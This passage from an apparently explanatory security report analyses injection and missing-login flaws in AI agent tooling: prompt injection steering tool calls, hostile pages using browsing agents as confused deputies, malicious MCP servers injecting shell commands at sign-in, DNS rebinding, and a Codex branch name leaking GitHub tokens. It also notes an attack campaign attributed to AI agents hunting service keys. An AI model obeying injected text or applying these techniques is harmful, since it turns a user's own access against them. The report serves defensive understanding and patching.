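Microsoft says "the AI model itself isn't the issue". In its view, the model turned language into tool calls as intended, and the flaw was that the framework and its tools trusted the result. Microsoft therefore advises developers to treat any argument the model can influence as though an attacker had chosen it. For example, they should treat a city name from the model with as much suspicion as one from a web form, and check a file location from the model before anything writes to it.

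The rule is good mainly because it works no matter how the model behaves. Both repairs changed only the framework, so they protect an agent equally well whether its model is easily misled or very resistant. The search for L'Aquila also supports Microsoft's position, since it fails even when the model does nothing wrong. Microsoft wrote the framework, so its position isn't an obvious attempt to avoid blame.

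Liu, Zhang and colleagues similarly attribute the flaws they found to developers who relied too much on the model's output and didn't check it. Developers often tried to protect their agents with instructions to the model, even where an ordinary check in the code would have been suitable. One example is TaskWeaver, an agent that Microsoft maintains. Its instructions told the model to reject requests that carried potential security risks, but the researchers still found an exploitable flaw.

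But the claim that the model isn't the issue goes too far. Microsoft lists prompt injection as a condition for the attack on the search filter. When the injected text comes from a web page, a model that obeys it is following instructions from somebody other than its user. Companies train their models not to do this, so it is hard to call it the intended behaviour. Liu, Deng and colleagues describe such attacks as relying on "the defects of both LLMs and apps", which seems more accurate.

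The test results also suggest that the model makes some difference. For 14 of their 34 flaws, Liu, Zhang and colleagues had to add text that overcame the model's instructions or safety training before a harmful version of the attack would work. In the earlier study, 7 of the 16 applications that allowed remote code execution required similar text. The models were a weak barrier, since fairly simple additions worked in every one of these cases, but the 2025 tests used GPT-4o, and newer models tend to resist better. Microsoft recommends monitoring prompts for malicious intent as well as the host for suspicious activity.

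A function argument can pass validation and still be wrong. If injected text causes a travel-booking agent to book a room in Lyon when the user wanted Paris, `Lyon` passes every check on city names. A download function restricted to one folder can still overwrite the wrong file in that folder. The framework can't check arguments against what the user wanted, so preventing these mistakes depends on the model or on a person who approves the action.

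Microsoft is therefore right about who had to repair these two flaws, but its rule is easiest to apply when an argument has a narrow purpose. A city name should be text to compare, and a download location should be inside a permitted folder. With a general shell tool like MS-Agent's, the argument is an entire command, and almost any command could be legitimate, so a developer who wants to follow the rule has little choice but to run the tool in a sandbox.

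## AutoGen Studio, mcp-remote and OpenCode: flaws in connecting agents to tool servers

The flaws in MS-Agent, CAI and Semantic Kernel were in tools that came with the framework. Agents also get tools from separate programs called tool servers, and the code that starts a server or signs in to one can have command injection flaws too. Flaws of this kind in AutoGen Studio, mcp-remote and OpenCode each let an outsider run commands on a developer's machine.

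### What MCP is

Many agents connect to tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released in November 2024. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, developers previously had to write a separate connection for every data source. With MCP, someone who wants agents to use a calendar writes one server for it, and any application with an MCP client can connect. The client is the part of the agent's surrounding program that fetches descriptions of the servers' tools for the model and sends the model's tool calls to the servers.

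The Model Context Protocol (MCP) website compares the standard to USB-C, the plug that fits many devices, and lists ChatGPT and the code editor Visual Studio Code among the products that support it. By July 2026, monthly downloads of the MCP software kits had passed 400 million, four times the number at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Automated systems probably account for many of these downloads, so the number of users is much smaller. Still, a common mistake in writing MCP clients can appear in many products.

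### Starting a local server

A local server runs on the same machine as the agent. To add one, the user puts an entry in a settings file that names a program and its arguments. For a made-up calendar server, it might look like this:

```
"calendar": {
  "command": "python",
  "args": ["calendar_server.py"]
}
```

Under the Model Context Protocol specification, the client launches this program itself. The two then exchange messages through the program's standard input and output, one message per line.

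The entry is a command, and the client will run whatever program it specifies. Cantina, a security company, points out that the official MCP SDK for TypeScript starts the program without a shell and passes the arguments as a list. This doesn't help if an outsider can choose the program, so the entry has to come from the user or someone the user trusts.

Some clients made it easy for outsiders to supply the entry by offering one-click installation, in which the user clicks a link or button and the client fills in the settings. A Model Context Protocol proposal warned that such clients could run the embedded command without showing it to the user. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* now requires them to show the exact command in full and get the user's approval. It also recommends sandboxing the local server, which otherwise has the same privileges as the client.

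Approval is a fairly weak protection here. The proposal itself warns that people get used to running anything labeled "MCP server", and even a careful user can't tell what an unfamiliar package does from its name.

OX Security, which sells tools for finding such flaws, blames the design of the standard. OX says it ran commands on six live platforms and that the design led to more than ten high- or critical-severity CVEs. According to OX, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was intended and that developers were responsible for checking the input.

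Anthropic has a point, since a standard for starting local programs has to let someone name a program. An allowlist in the official kits would also help less than it seems, because many servers start through general launchers such as `python`, which can run almost anything. But if OX's count is right, many developers let outsiders fill in these entries without realising they were accepting commands. Clearer warnings in the kits might have prevented some of these mistakes.

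### Signing in to a remote server

A remote server runs on somebody else's machine, and the client connects to it over the web. The user's machine doesn't have to start a new program, but the server may have to identify the user, for example to open the right calendar. For this, MCP uses OAuth, a widely used standard that lets people sign in on a web page without giving the application their password. The application instead gets a token, a string of characters that proves it has permission.

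The sign-in rules in the Model Context Protocol specification work roughly like this:

1. The client contacts the server, which refuses the request because it has no token.
2. The client looks up where to sign in. The server's reply leads it to a sign-in service, which may belong to the server's owner or to another company, and the client obtains the address of the sign-in page.
3. The client opens that address in the user's browser.
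4. The user signs in, and the client receives a token that it includes in later requests.

In the third step, the client takes the sign-in address from a server on another machine and passes it to a program on the user's machine. The client can't require the user to supply the address, because normally only the server knows where people should sign in. So either the user has to trust the server, or the client has to handle the address in a way that prevents a malicious one from doing harm. Requiring users to sign in doesn't protect them, because all this happens before they have signed in.

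The Model Context Protocol's security guidance requires clients at this point to accept only web addresses (`http` or `https`) and to open them without a shell. Both mcp-remote and OpenCode used a shell on Windows.

### AutoGen Studio's three weaknesses

AutoGen Studio is a graphical tool for building and trying out agents with AutoGen, Microsoft Research's framework for multi-agent systems. On June 18, 2026, Microsoft described how a web page could combine three weaknesses to run programs on a developer's machine through a development version of the tool.

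The first flaw was that AutoGen Studio trusted anything on the same machine. It runs as a small web server on the developer's own computer. The development version accepted connections for starting MCP servers only from pages that appeared to come from the same computer, and it assumed those pages were safe.

The second was a missing login check. Developers can turn on a login for AutoGen Studio, but the shared code that enforces it skipped the MCP connection. The programmers had meant the connection's own code to do the check, but nobody wrote that part. A developer who turned on the login protected the rest of the application, but probably assumed the login covered the MCP connection too.

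The third was that AutoGen Studio took the command for launching an MCP server from whoever opened the connection. It ran the program they named, with the arguments they gave, without checking that it was an MCP server. Microsoft classes this as command injection (CWE-78), but better escaping would not have helped, because the caller supplied the entire command.

### Why "same machine means trusted" fails when an agent browses

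Many developer tools accept connections from their own machine without a password because they assume outsiders can't connect from there. But a script on a hostile web page can run on the visitor's machine and try to connect to other programs there. Browsers therefore report the site a script came from, called its origin, so that a local program can refuse connections from other sites. Microsoft considers this the right control for a person who opens a hostile page in a browser tab.

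An agent that browses the web routinely loads strangers' pages on the machine where it runs. Microsoft's researchers demonstrated the problem with a small agent that summarised web pages, running on the same computer as AutoGen Studio. When a user asked for a summary of a hostile page, the agent opened it in its own browser. A script on the page then connected to AutoGen Studio, which started the Windows calculator under the developer's account. An attacker could have started any program the developer was allowed to run.

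Microsoft doesn't fully explain how the script passed the origin check. It says that anything the agent's browser loads takes on the identity of the local machine, but a browser normally reports the site a page came from, regardless of who operates the browser or where. Microsoft describes the demonstration as controlled and local, so the test page may have come from the same computer.

The same risk exists when an agent runs code that connects to local programs directly, with no browser to report an origin. If a stranger's text influences such an agent, the agent becomes a confused deputy, using its authority on the stranger's behalf. Part of that authority comes from running on the developer's machine. A local program therefore can't assume the developer wanted a request just because it came from the same machine. It has to require a login or a secret that a web page wouldn't have.

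OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, had an earlier flaw of this kind. According to GitLab's *OpenCode's Unauthenticated HTTP Server Allows Arbitrary Command Execution*, OpenCode automatically started a local web server with no login, which any program on the machine could use to run shell commands. Any website could do the same, because OpenCode had set the browser's restrictions too loosely. A developer could therefore be attacked just by visiting a hostile site, with no browsing agent involved.

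MCP clients can also expose local programs when they look up where to sign in. A hostile server can give the client addresses that lead to services on the client's own machine or private network. The client then contacts those services using network access that the server's owner doesn't have. Model Context Protocol advises clients to block most such addresses. It recommends that local MCP servers communicate through standard input and output, which limits access to the client that started the server, or require a token if they use a web connection.

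### How Microsoft repaired AutoGen Studio

AutoGen's maintainers changed AutoGen Studio so that it no longer takes the launch command from the connection. The caller must first submit the command in a separate request. AutoGen Studio stores it under a random identifier, and the connection can only refer to that identifier. The maintainers also put the MCP routes behind the normal login check.

Microsoft doesn't mention an allowlist of programs among the changes, although it recommends one to developers who build on AutoGen. The login is optional, so the fix presumably works best for people who have turned the login on. Microsoft also advises developers to keep AutoGen Studio in an isolated environment and not to run it alongside a browsing agent that handles untrusted content.

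The affected code never reached a published package. Microsoft's researchers searched all 55 Python files in version 0.4.2.2, then the current release on PyPI, and did not find the MCP connection. The flaw exposed only developers who built AutoGen Studio from its public code repository after the MCP feature was added and before the flaw was fixed. There were probably few of them, so the case matters mostly as a warning about other local tools with the same design.

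### How a hostile server ran commands through mcp-remote

Many early MCP applications could start local servers but could not connect to remote ones. A small program called mcp-remote made this possible. The user lists mcp-remote in the application's settings as if it were a local server, with the remote server's address as an argument, and it passes messages between the two. Coverage in Cloudflare's documentation and a Hugging Face blog post helped it spread.

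In July 2025, the software security company JFrog disclosed CVE-2025-6514, a flaw in mcp-remote. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) traces the flaw to how the program opens the sign-in page. The program took the page's address from the server and passed it to `open`, a popular JavaScript package that opens files and web addresses. On Windows, `open` put the address inside a command for the PowerShell shell. PowerShell has punctuation for running a command inside text, so a hostile server could supply an address containing a command that PowerShell would run.

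On macOS and Linux, `open` didn't use a shell, but a hostile server could still supply an address that refers to a program on the user's own computer, and opening it might start that program. JFrog found that an attacker could run programs this way with only limited control over their arguments, and thought that further research might lead to full control. MCP's guidance needs both of its rules because avoiding the shell would have stopped the injected commands on Windows, while accepting only web addresses would have stopped the attack on macOS and Linux.

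The attacker could run the hostile server or take over a legitimate one. If the connection was unencrypted, an attacker on the same local network could also replace the server's replies. JFrog considered this likely because people tend to trust servers on their own network and connect to them without encryption.

Once the server was in the settings, saving them or restarting the application was enough to make mcp-remote connect, and it opened the sign-in address as soon as the server required a login. The flaw affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and version 0.1.16 fixes it. JFrog's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), the formal advisory, credits Or Peles with the discovery and gives a severity score of 9.6. INCIBE-CERT's *CVE-2025-6514*, an entry from Spain's national response team, shows the factors behind the score, including "user interaction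 required". An assessment in MITRE's public record, *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), listed no known exploitation, but it dates from the day of disclosure.

Other clients soon turned out to have similar problems. Veria Labs' *From MCP to Shell* (September 2025) reports that a malicious server could take control of a user's computer through either of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* warns in particular about third-party packages that open the browser, and notes that functions built into programming languages, such as Python's `webbrowser`, are generally safer. A developer could therefore follow the sign-in steps correctly and still introduce the flaw by using a third-party package to open the browser.

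### OpenCode's flaw at sign-in

More than a year after JFrog's report, OpenCode, a coding agent with over 218,000 stars on GitHub, turned out to have almost the same flaw. Pillar Security, an AI security company, reported it privately on August 29, 2026 and disclosed it on October 19. According to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In on Windows* (2026), OpenCode also passed the server's sign-in address to `open`, which built a PowerShell command around it without escaping the address.

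The flaw affected OpenCode only on Windows and on the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), which runs Linux programs inside Windows. An attacker could use it only if the developer added a remote server that the attacker controlled or later took over, for example by acquiring an expired domain name, and then started the sign-in. Listing the server in the settings or opening a session was not enough, which makes this flaw somewhat harder to exploit than the one in mcp-remote. Once the sign-in began, the command ran without further approval.

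Anomaly, which makes OpenCode, fixed the flaw on September 28 in version 1.18.33. Versions 1.0.137 to 1.18.32 are vulnerable. The new version checks that the address is a web address, but Pillar's researchers argue that this check alone would have failed, because an ordinary `https` address can contain a hostile command. *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (Poireault, 2026) reports that they consider the update to `open` crucial, because the newer release quotes the address correctly and PowerShell treats it as plain text. They recommend that developers keep untrusted addresses out of shell commands.

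Somebody reported the `open` package's behaviour on Windows as a command injection risk in 2023, and the maintainers fixed it in version 11, but OpenCode kept using an older version. Developers often delay major updates because they can break other code. Here the delay left a known risk in a program that many people run with access to all their work.

Pillar proposed a severity score of 9.8, which looks slightly too high. Under CVSS 3.1, a flaw that requires user action can't score above 9.6, and this one requires the developer to start the sign-in. Either score would be rated critical.

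### Whether a hostile tool server is the user's problem

Anomaly fixed the flaw but did not request a CVE number or publish an advisory. It described the change as a refactor, or tidying of the code, and did not mention security in the release notes. When Pillar asked it to reconsider, Anomaly replied that malicious MCP servers fall outside its threat model. OpenCode's security policy places servers that users configure "outside our trust boundary". But The Hacker News points out that Anomaly has published advisories for other OpenCode flaws this year.

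The policy makes sense for local servers. A local server is a program the user has chosen to run, usually with the user's own privileges, so a malicious one can do damage without any flaw in OpenCode. A client can protect the user from such a program only by sandboxing it.

A remote server is different because it runs on another machine. A user who adds a remote calendar server agrees to send it requests and let the agent read its answers, but doesn't agree to let its owner run programs on the user's computer. Even if the user checked the server carefully, an attacker could take it over a year later. MCP's guidance treats hostile servers as a threat that clients must handle, and forbids using a shell at this step. Anomaly's policy is therefore too broad. The maintainer of mcp-remote took the better approach by promptly fixing a nearly identical flaw, which did receive a CVE number.

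Because the flaw has no CVE number, scanning tools won't flag old versions of OpenCode, so a company has to check the version on each developer's machine. The CVE Program could still arrange for a number, even if Anomaly disagrees.

### Who must be hostile, and whether the model matters

| | AutoGen Studio | mcp-remote | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be hostile | Someone who controls content on a page that the agent opens | The remote server's operator, someone who has taken it over, or someone who can alter an unencrypted connection | The remote server's operator or someone who has taken it over |
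| What the user must do | Run a browsing agent on the same machine and let it open the page | Add the server and start the application | Add the server and start the sign-in |
| Must the model be misled? | No, though it can help | No | No |

AutoGen Studio's flaw was the easiest to exploit. An attacker could use their own web page or, as Microsoft notes, a malicious comment on a legitimate news site. To exploit the other two flaws, an attacker had to persuade somebody to add a server, take over a server that people already used or, with mcp-remote, tamper with an unencrypted connection. But the flaws in mcp-remote and OpenCode were probably more dangerous in practice, because many developers had those tools installed, while almost nobody had the vulnerable version of AutoGen Studio.

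The model plays a much smaller part here than in the attacks on MS-Agent and CAI. With mcp-remote and OpenCode, the server sends the harmful address directly to the client's sign-in code, without a tool call for a person to approve. The model doesn't have to read the address, so even a model that resisted every malicious instruction wouldn't prevent the attack.

In AutoGen Studio's case, the model only had to open the page, which the user had asked it to do. An attacker could also use prompt injection to steer the agent to a page that nobody had requested, and Microsoft suggests using its own filter to detect such injections. As Microsoft acknowledges, the filter can't stop the script once the page has loaded, because the browser runs the script without involving the model.

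## Langflow, PraisonAI and Paperclip: agent servers that strangers can reach

An attacker who exploits mcp-remote or OpenCode has to wait for a developer to connect to a hostile server. Many agent platforms are servers themselves, so anyone who can reach one over the network can send it a request. If the platform runs what the request contains without checking who sent it, the attacker doesn't need to mislead a model or rely on a careless user. Langflow, PraisonAI and Paperclip all let strangers in without a proper login, though only some of their flaws are injection flaws.

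Attackers can search the internet for such servers automatically, so there is more evidence of real attacks here than in the earlier cases. Headlines often overstate this evidence by using "exploited" for laboratory demonstrations and probing as well as for exploitation. In a laboratory demonstration, a researcher runs a command on their own test server to show that an attack works. In probing, someone sends requests to other people's servers to find out which ones have the flaw. In exploitation, an outsider uses the flaw on someone else's system to run code, take data or do other harm.

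CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* lists flaws that attackers have used in real attacks. US federal civilian agencies must address each listed flaw by a set date. A listing is good evidence of exploitation, but it usually omits the identity and number of victims.

### Langflow's code checker

Langflow is an open-source tool for building agents as diagrams, called flows. The user places components such as a model, a search tool and a database on the screen and connects them. The components contain Python code, which a Langflow server runs as part of its normal work, so the server's security depends largely on who can supply that code.

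Langflow versions before 1.3.0 had a function that checked whether a component's code was valid. An outsider could use it to run code on the server without logging in. The security company Intruder's page on the flaw, *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), gives a publication date of April 7, 2025 and a severity score of 9.8. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on May 5.

CISA called this a missing authentication flaw, while NVD classifies it as code injection. Both are right, because strangers could reach the function without logging in and then use it to inject code. Langflow's developers fixed it by requiring a login. A logged-in user may still be able to run code this way, which matters if several people share a server.

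Attackers were still using the flaw 19 months later. Intruder collected social media posts from November 2026 that describe an attack on a decoy server run by VulnCheck, another security company. The attack came from an internet address that Microsoft had linked to a campaign carried out by AI agents, and the attacker was looking for keys to AI services.

### A public function that ran visitors' code

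The next flaw, CVE-2026-33017, was in the function that prepares public flows. Langflow's users can make a flow public, for example to offer a question-answering agent on a company website. Visitors to the site have no account, so this function has to work without a login.

The server should have used only the flow that the owner had stored. But a visitor could send a different flow and the server would use that instead, according to the CVE record reproduced by GCVE (2026), a European database of flaws. The visitor's flow could contain any Python code, which the server ran without a sandbox. Perhaps this option came from an editor, where it makes sense to let a logged-in user test changes before saving them.

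The developers had required a login for the code checker, but doing the same here would have made public flows useless. The natural fix is to ignore any flow that a visitor sends. According to the record, the flaw has a severity score of 9.3 and is fixed in version 1.9.0.

Both this flaw and the one in the code checker are code injection, even though some attackers then used Python to start shell commands.

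CISA listed CVE-2026-33017 on March 25, 2026 and gave agencies until April 8 to fix it. Version 1.9.0 came out on April 14, after the deadline, according to *CVE-2026-33497* (2026), a report on another Langflow flaw by the security company CrowdSec. However, NVD treats the earlier version 1.8.2 as safe, and CISA's additions to the record link to that release as a patch. Agencies therefore probably had a fix in time, though the sources disagree on whether 1.8.2 was enough.

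### What intruders took from Langflow servers

The best account of the attacks is *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), by the cloud security company Sysdig. Langflow's developers published an advisory about the flaw on March 17 at 20:05 UTC. Within hours, Sysdig set up decoy Langflow servers with several cloud providers. The first attack arrived at 16:04 the next day, about 20 hours after the advisory. The CVE record appeared only on March 20, so a company that relied on CVE records alone would have learned of the flaw after the attacks had begun.

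The earliest attackers used an automated scanner. It ran a harmless command on each decoy and sent the result back, which confirmed that the flaw could be exploited. Attackers with their own scripts followed within hours. They listed folders, and one tried to download and run another program.

The most thorough intruder copied the server's environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts. Langflow's users often keep database passwords and keys for AI and cloud services there. The intruder also searched for databases and settings files and read the secrets in them. Upgrading Langflow doesn't disable stolen keys, so Sysdig advises owners of exposed servers to replace their keys and passwords as well.

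Sysdig's title says attackers "compromised Langflow AI pipelines in 20 hours", but the servers it watched were its own decoys. The attackers didn't know this, so their behaviour is good evidence of how quickly they move and what they want, but weak evidence of how many real servers they broke into. Sysdig recorded attacks from six addresses in 48 hours, but it thinks one operator used four of them and another probably used the other two. CISA's listing supports the claim that attackers exploited the flaw, but it may not be independent evidence, because CISA's additions to the record also link to Sysdig's report.

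### How quickly attacks follow disclosure

The attacks on Langflow began before anyone had published working attack code. The attackers worked from the advisory, which named the faulty function and explained how it came to run code. The developers could have left out some of this detail, but users also needed it to check whether they were exposed and to block the function until they could upgrade.

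Sysdig says the attacks fit a wider trend. It cites the Zero Day Clock, a project that tracks how long attackers take to exploit flaws, which found that the median time fell from 771 days in 2018 to a matter of hours in 2024. Organisations take about 20 days to install a patch. The median covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and most flaws are never exploited, so the comparison overstates the risk from a typical flaw. Sysdig also sells tools that watch for attacks on running systems, which it recommends as the main defence when patches come too late. But the 20 hours are a direct measurement, so weekly updates are too slow for a server that is open to the internet and has a flaw this simple.

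Langflow's users have also needed to upgrade repeatedly. CrowdSec counted six Langflow flaws in CISA's catalogue by August 27, 2026. One was CVE-2026-9198, another code injection flaw that strangers could exploit. It affected versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026), so strangers can still take over a server that was last upgraded in April, to 1.9.0. In September, Arghire's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (2026) reported attacks through CVE-2026-0768, which also let outsiders run Python without logging in. Version 1.13.0 fixed two more critical flaws in November, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026).

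Some attacks on Langflow use flaws other than injection. CrowdSec saw 275 addresses send requests that matched CVE-2026-33497, a path traversal flaw that lets a stranger read files on the server, including the key that signs Langflow's login tokens. A single request can both test for the flaw and steal the key, so counting requests doesn't separate probing from exploitation.

### PraisonAI and the scanner that arrived in under four hours

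PraisonAI is an open-source framework for running several agents together. On May 11, 2026, its maintainers disclosed CVE-2026-44338, a flaw in an old web server included in the package. The server's code had the login switched off, so anyone who could reach it could see the list of agents and start the workflow its owner had set up.

This is a missing login, not an injection flaw, because the stranger starts the owner's workflow without supplying any code. The damage depends on what the workflow does. If it summarises public news, a stranger can read the summaries and run up the owner's bill for the AI model. If it can send emails or change files, a stranger can trigger those actions. The flaw affects versions 2.5.6 to 4.6.33, and version 4.6.34 fixes it. Its severity score is 7.3, lower than the Langflow flaws' scores.

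News reports said that attackers had exploited the flaw 3 hours and 44 minutes after disclosure. The figure comes from Sysdig, which published it the next day (Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-44338*), and The Hacker News (2026) quotes the details. The advisory appeared at 13:56 UTC, and the first request aimed at the flaw arrived at 17:40 from a scanner that identified itself as "CVE-Detector/1.0". The scanner made two passes of about 70 requests each. The first looked for files and pages that many kinds of web server expose by mistake, and the second concentrated on agent software. The scanner requested PraisonAI's list of agents without logging in, and the server returned it, but the scanner never tried to start a workflow.

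The probe proves that somebody had added PraisonAI to an automated scanner within four hours, and that the flaw worked on at least one server that strangers could reach. That server may have been a decoy, as SecureW2's *The May 2026 AI Agent Framework RCE Wave* says. The probe doesn't prove that anyone ran an agent or stole a key. It also doesn't prove that the person behind it was hostile, since researchers and security companies scan for new flaws too. But a list of vulnerable servers is useful to an attacker, and Sysdig could not have seen what happened on servers it wasn't watching.

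Sources disagree on whether attackers successfully exploited the PraisonAI flaw. Daily Security Review's *PraisonAI CVE-2026-44338 Exploited 3h44m After Public Disclosure* overstates the evidence in its title. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Targeted PraisonAI Vulnerability Hours After Disclosure* more carefully reports "exploitation attempts". SecureW2 describes the same event both as exploitation and as probing by a scanner. GCVE (2026) shows that KEVIntel, a private list of exploited flaws, marks it as a successful exploitation with 70% confidence.

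"Probed" is more accurate than "exploited" here, because most readers would take "exploited" to mean that a stranger had run the agents. There is still an argument for "exploited", since the maintainers count reading the list of agents among the flaw's possible effects, and the scanner did read it. The two Sysdig reports also don't show that attackers sped up from 20 hours in March to under four in May, because the attackers in March ran code, while the scanner in May only read a list.

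### Paperclip's three flaws

Paperclip manages teams of agents, which it groups into "companies". Its developers promote it as a way to run businesses without human staff. A user can import a company from files that define its agents and the commands they run, and Paperclip runs those commands with the server's privileges. This is a normal feature, but it means that "agent configuration is code", as Layani (2026) writes in *Breaking the Paperclip*, and that anyone who can import a company can run commands on the server.

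In August 2026, Layani's employer, Oasis Security, disclosed three flaws that affected two ways of running Paperclip. In authenticated mode, people log in to a server, often over a network. In local mode, Paperclip runs on a developer's own computer and treats every request as coming from an administrator.

The most serious flaw, CVE-2026-41679, affected authenticated mode and has the maximum score of 10. By default, anyone could create an account without confirming an email address, and new users could approve their own requests for greater access. Paperclip allowed only administrators to create a company directly, but it had a weaker check on importing one, which also creates a company. A stranger could therefore import a company and run commands on the server.

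Another flaw in authenticated mode, with a score of 8.3, let outsiders read data about the agents and the state of the server because several functions didn't check who was calling them. Outsiders could not run commands through this flaw alone.

In local mode, a hostile web page could use a technique called DNS rebinding to control Paperclip through the developer's browser. Browsers normally stop a page on one site from reading or controlling another site, and they tell sites apart by name. But a site's owner can change which machine its name points to, and can switch it to the visitor's own computer after the page has loaded. Because the name is the same, the browser lets the page communicate with whatever is running there. Paperclip treated the page's requests as an administrator's, so the page could import an agent and run commands. This flaw scores 9.6.

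Like AutoGen Studio, Paperclip trusted requests from the same machine, but a developer could trigger this attack by opening the page in an ordinary browser, without a browsing agent.

### Paperclip's fixes and the evidence of attacks

Paperclip now allows only administrators to import a new company. In local mode, it checks the site name in each request, so it can reject a request addressed to an attacker's site. Mascellino (2026), in *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands*, reports that version 0.3.1 fixed the local-mode flaw and version 2026.416.0 fixed the other two. Layani gives 2026.416.0 for all three. The difference may come from a change in how the project numbers its versions.

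The CVE record for the worst flaw is also inconsistent. Its description lists 2026.416.0 as the fixed version, but its list of affected versions stops before 2026.410.0. A scanning tool that relies on the list could miss vulnerable copies, so users should check that they have at least 2026.416.0. The fixes don't make a stranger's company safe to import, since an administrator who imports one still lets its author choose commands that the server will run. Layani recommends reviewing and testing agent configurations like any other code.

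None of these three flaws involves injection. The CVE record lists the worst one under improper authentication, missing authorisation and insecure default settings, because Paperclip ran commands as designed but for unauthorised people. A fourth flaw, which the same version fixed, does involve injection. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-41208* (2026), someone with an agent's key could run operating system commands on the server. GitLab explains that the server ran text from the agent's settings as a shell command when it prepared the agent's workspace. A compromised agent could therefore take over the server that controls it.

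Oasis Security's findings are laboratory demonstrations. CISA's April assessment of CVE-2026-41679 also recorded only that demonstration code existed. But the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the network of national response teams keep a list that marks this flaw as exploited from August 17 (GCVE, 2026). The entry gives the type of exploitation as "unknown" and includes no victims' names, so the evidence is much weaker than for Langflow.

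The EU listing came four months after the fix and 13 days after Oasis's report. The report may have drawn attackers' attention, but the maintainers' advisory had been public since April, and August 17 may be only the day someone reported the attacks. Field Effect, a security company, notes that Metasploit, a widely used testing toolkit, has an attack module for this flaw, so an attacker no longer needs much skill.

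### Which flaws in CISA's catalogue are injection flaws

CISA has listed several other flaws in software that agents depend on. The most confusing are two in LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from applications to many AI models and can also connect them to MCP tools. The table shows these alongside the main Langflow listings and two tools with more general uses that reports often group with them.

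| Flaw | Date CISA listed it | Type given | Is it injection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow, CVE-2025-3248 | May 5, 2025 | Missing authentication | Yes, code injection |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | March 25, 2026 | Code injection | Yes |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42271 | June 2026 | Command injection | Yes |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-9198 | August 4, 2026 | Code injection | Yes |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-59822 | September 2, 2026 | Improper authentication | No |
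| Starlette, CVE-2026-48710 | September 2, 2026 | HTTP request smuggling | No |
| Kestra, CVE-2026-49869 | September 2, 2026 | OS command injection | Debatable |

LiteLLM's June injection flaw was in a function for previewing an MCP server. The function accepted the command for starting the server, so any logged-in user could run commands on the host (The Hacker News, 2026). AutoGen Studio had almost the same weakness. CISA had evidence of attacks on LiteLLM, but Help Net Security found no public details about them (*LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*).

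The flaw that CISA listed in September is a faulty login check in LiteLLM. When a caller's key failed the check, LiteLLM could fall back on another sign-in method and let the caller reach its MCP tools. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026) and the official record, MITRE's *LiteLLM* (2026), both classify it as an authentication flaw. Anyone who calls it an injection flaw has probably confused it with the one listed in June. Version 1.83.7 fixes the injection flaw, but fixing the login flaw requires 1.84.0.

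CISA added seven flaws on September 2, and reports disagree about which of them concern AI. Callahan (2026), in *Three-of-Seven CISA KEV Additions Now Target AI Infrastructure*, counts LiteLLM, Starlette and JFrog Artifactory. Artifactory is a general store for software packages, so calling it AI infrastructure is a stretch. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) names Kestra instead. Starlette, a Python web framework that many AI servers use, and Kestra, which runs automated workflows, are also general tools. Starlette's flaw concerns how servers separate one web request from the next, so it is not command injection.

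Of these, CISA labels only Kestra's flaw as injection, as Security Arsenal's *CISA KEV Alert* (2026) shows, and even that label is doubtful. FireCompass (2026), a security testing company, traces the flaw to a login check that Kestra skipped for some web addresses. This let a stranger create a workflow containing a script, which Kestra would run as it does for legitimate users. If this account is right, the flaw is closer to Paperclip's than to command injection in the strict sense, and escaping the text would not have fixed it. There is clearer evidence that attackers exploited the flaw. According to FireCompass, CISA described attackers who gained remote control of Kestra servers, looked for other containers and installed cryptocurrency-mining software.

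## Codex and Cline: agents that hold keys to code repositories

Intruders on Langflow servers often looked for keys to other services. Coding agents carry such keys because they have to fetch a developer's code and send changes back. Two cases that became public in early 2026 show what a stranger can gain from these keys. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, researchers found a command injection flaw that exposed users' access to GitHub, where many companies and open-source projects keep their code. At Cline, another coding agent, an automated helper that could run shell commands read bug reports from strangers. Somebody later used one of Cline's publishing keys to release a version that the maintainers had not approved.

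### A branch name that reached a shell

Codex works on repositories, which each hold one project's code and its history. A repository can have several branches, or separate lines of work, with names such as `main` or `fix-login`. When a user gives Codex a task in the cloud, OpenAI's servers start a container and download the chosen branch into it, where the agent works. To download private code, the container needs a token that lets it act on GitHub as the user.

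Tyler Jespersen, a researcher at the security company BeyondTrust, found that Codex put the branch name into a shell command without making it safe first. According to The Hacker News (2026), a crafted name could run other commands inside the container and retrieve the token. It was the same mistake as in the `reports; date` example. GitHub's rules for branch names don't make a name safe to put in a shell command. A branch name looks like a harmless label, which may be why nobody treated it as untrusted input.

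The attacker could be anyone able to name a branch that the victim would use, such as someone with access to a shared repository or the owner of a repository that the victim chose to work on. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026) explains that one malicious branch name could affect every Codex user who worked on that branch. Checking the name on the screen offered little protection, because the researchers managed to hide the suspicious part.

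BeyondTrust found the same weakness in Codex's code reviews, which start when someone mentions Codex in a GitHub comment. The reviews exposed a different kind of token, which GitHub issues to an installed application instead of a person.

The Codex flaw was command injection in the classical sense. The injected command ran while OpenAI's software was preparing the container, so the attack didn't depend on the model, as with mcp-remote.

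### What the GitHub token allowed

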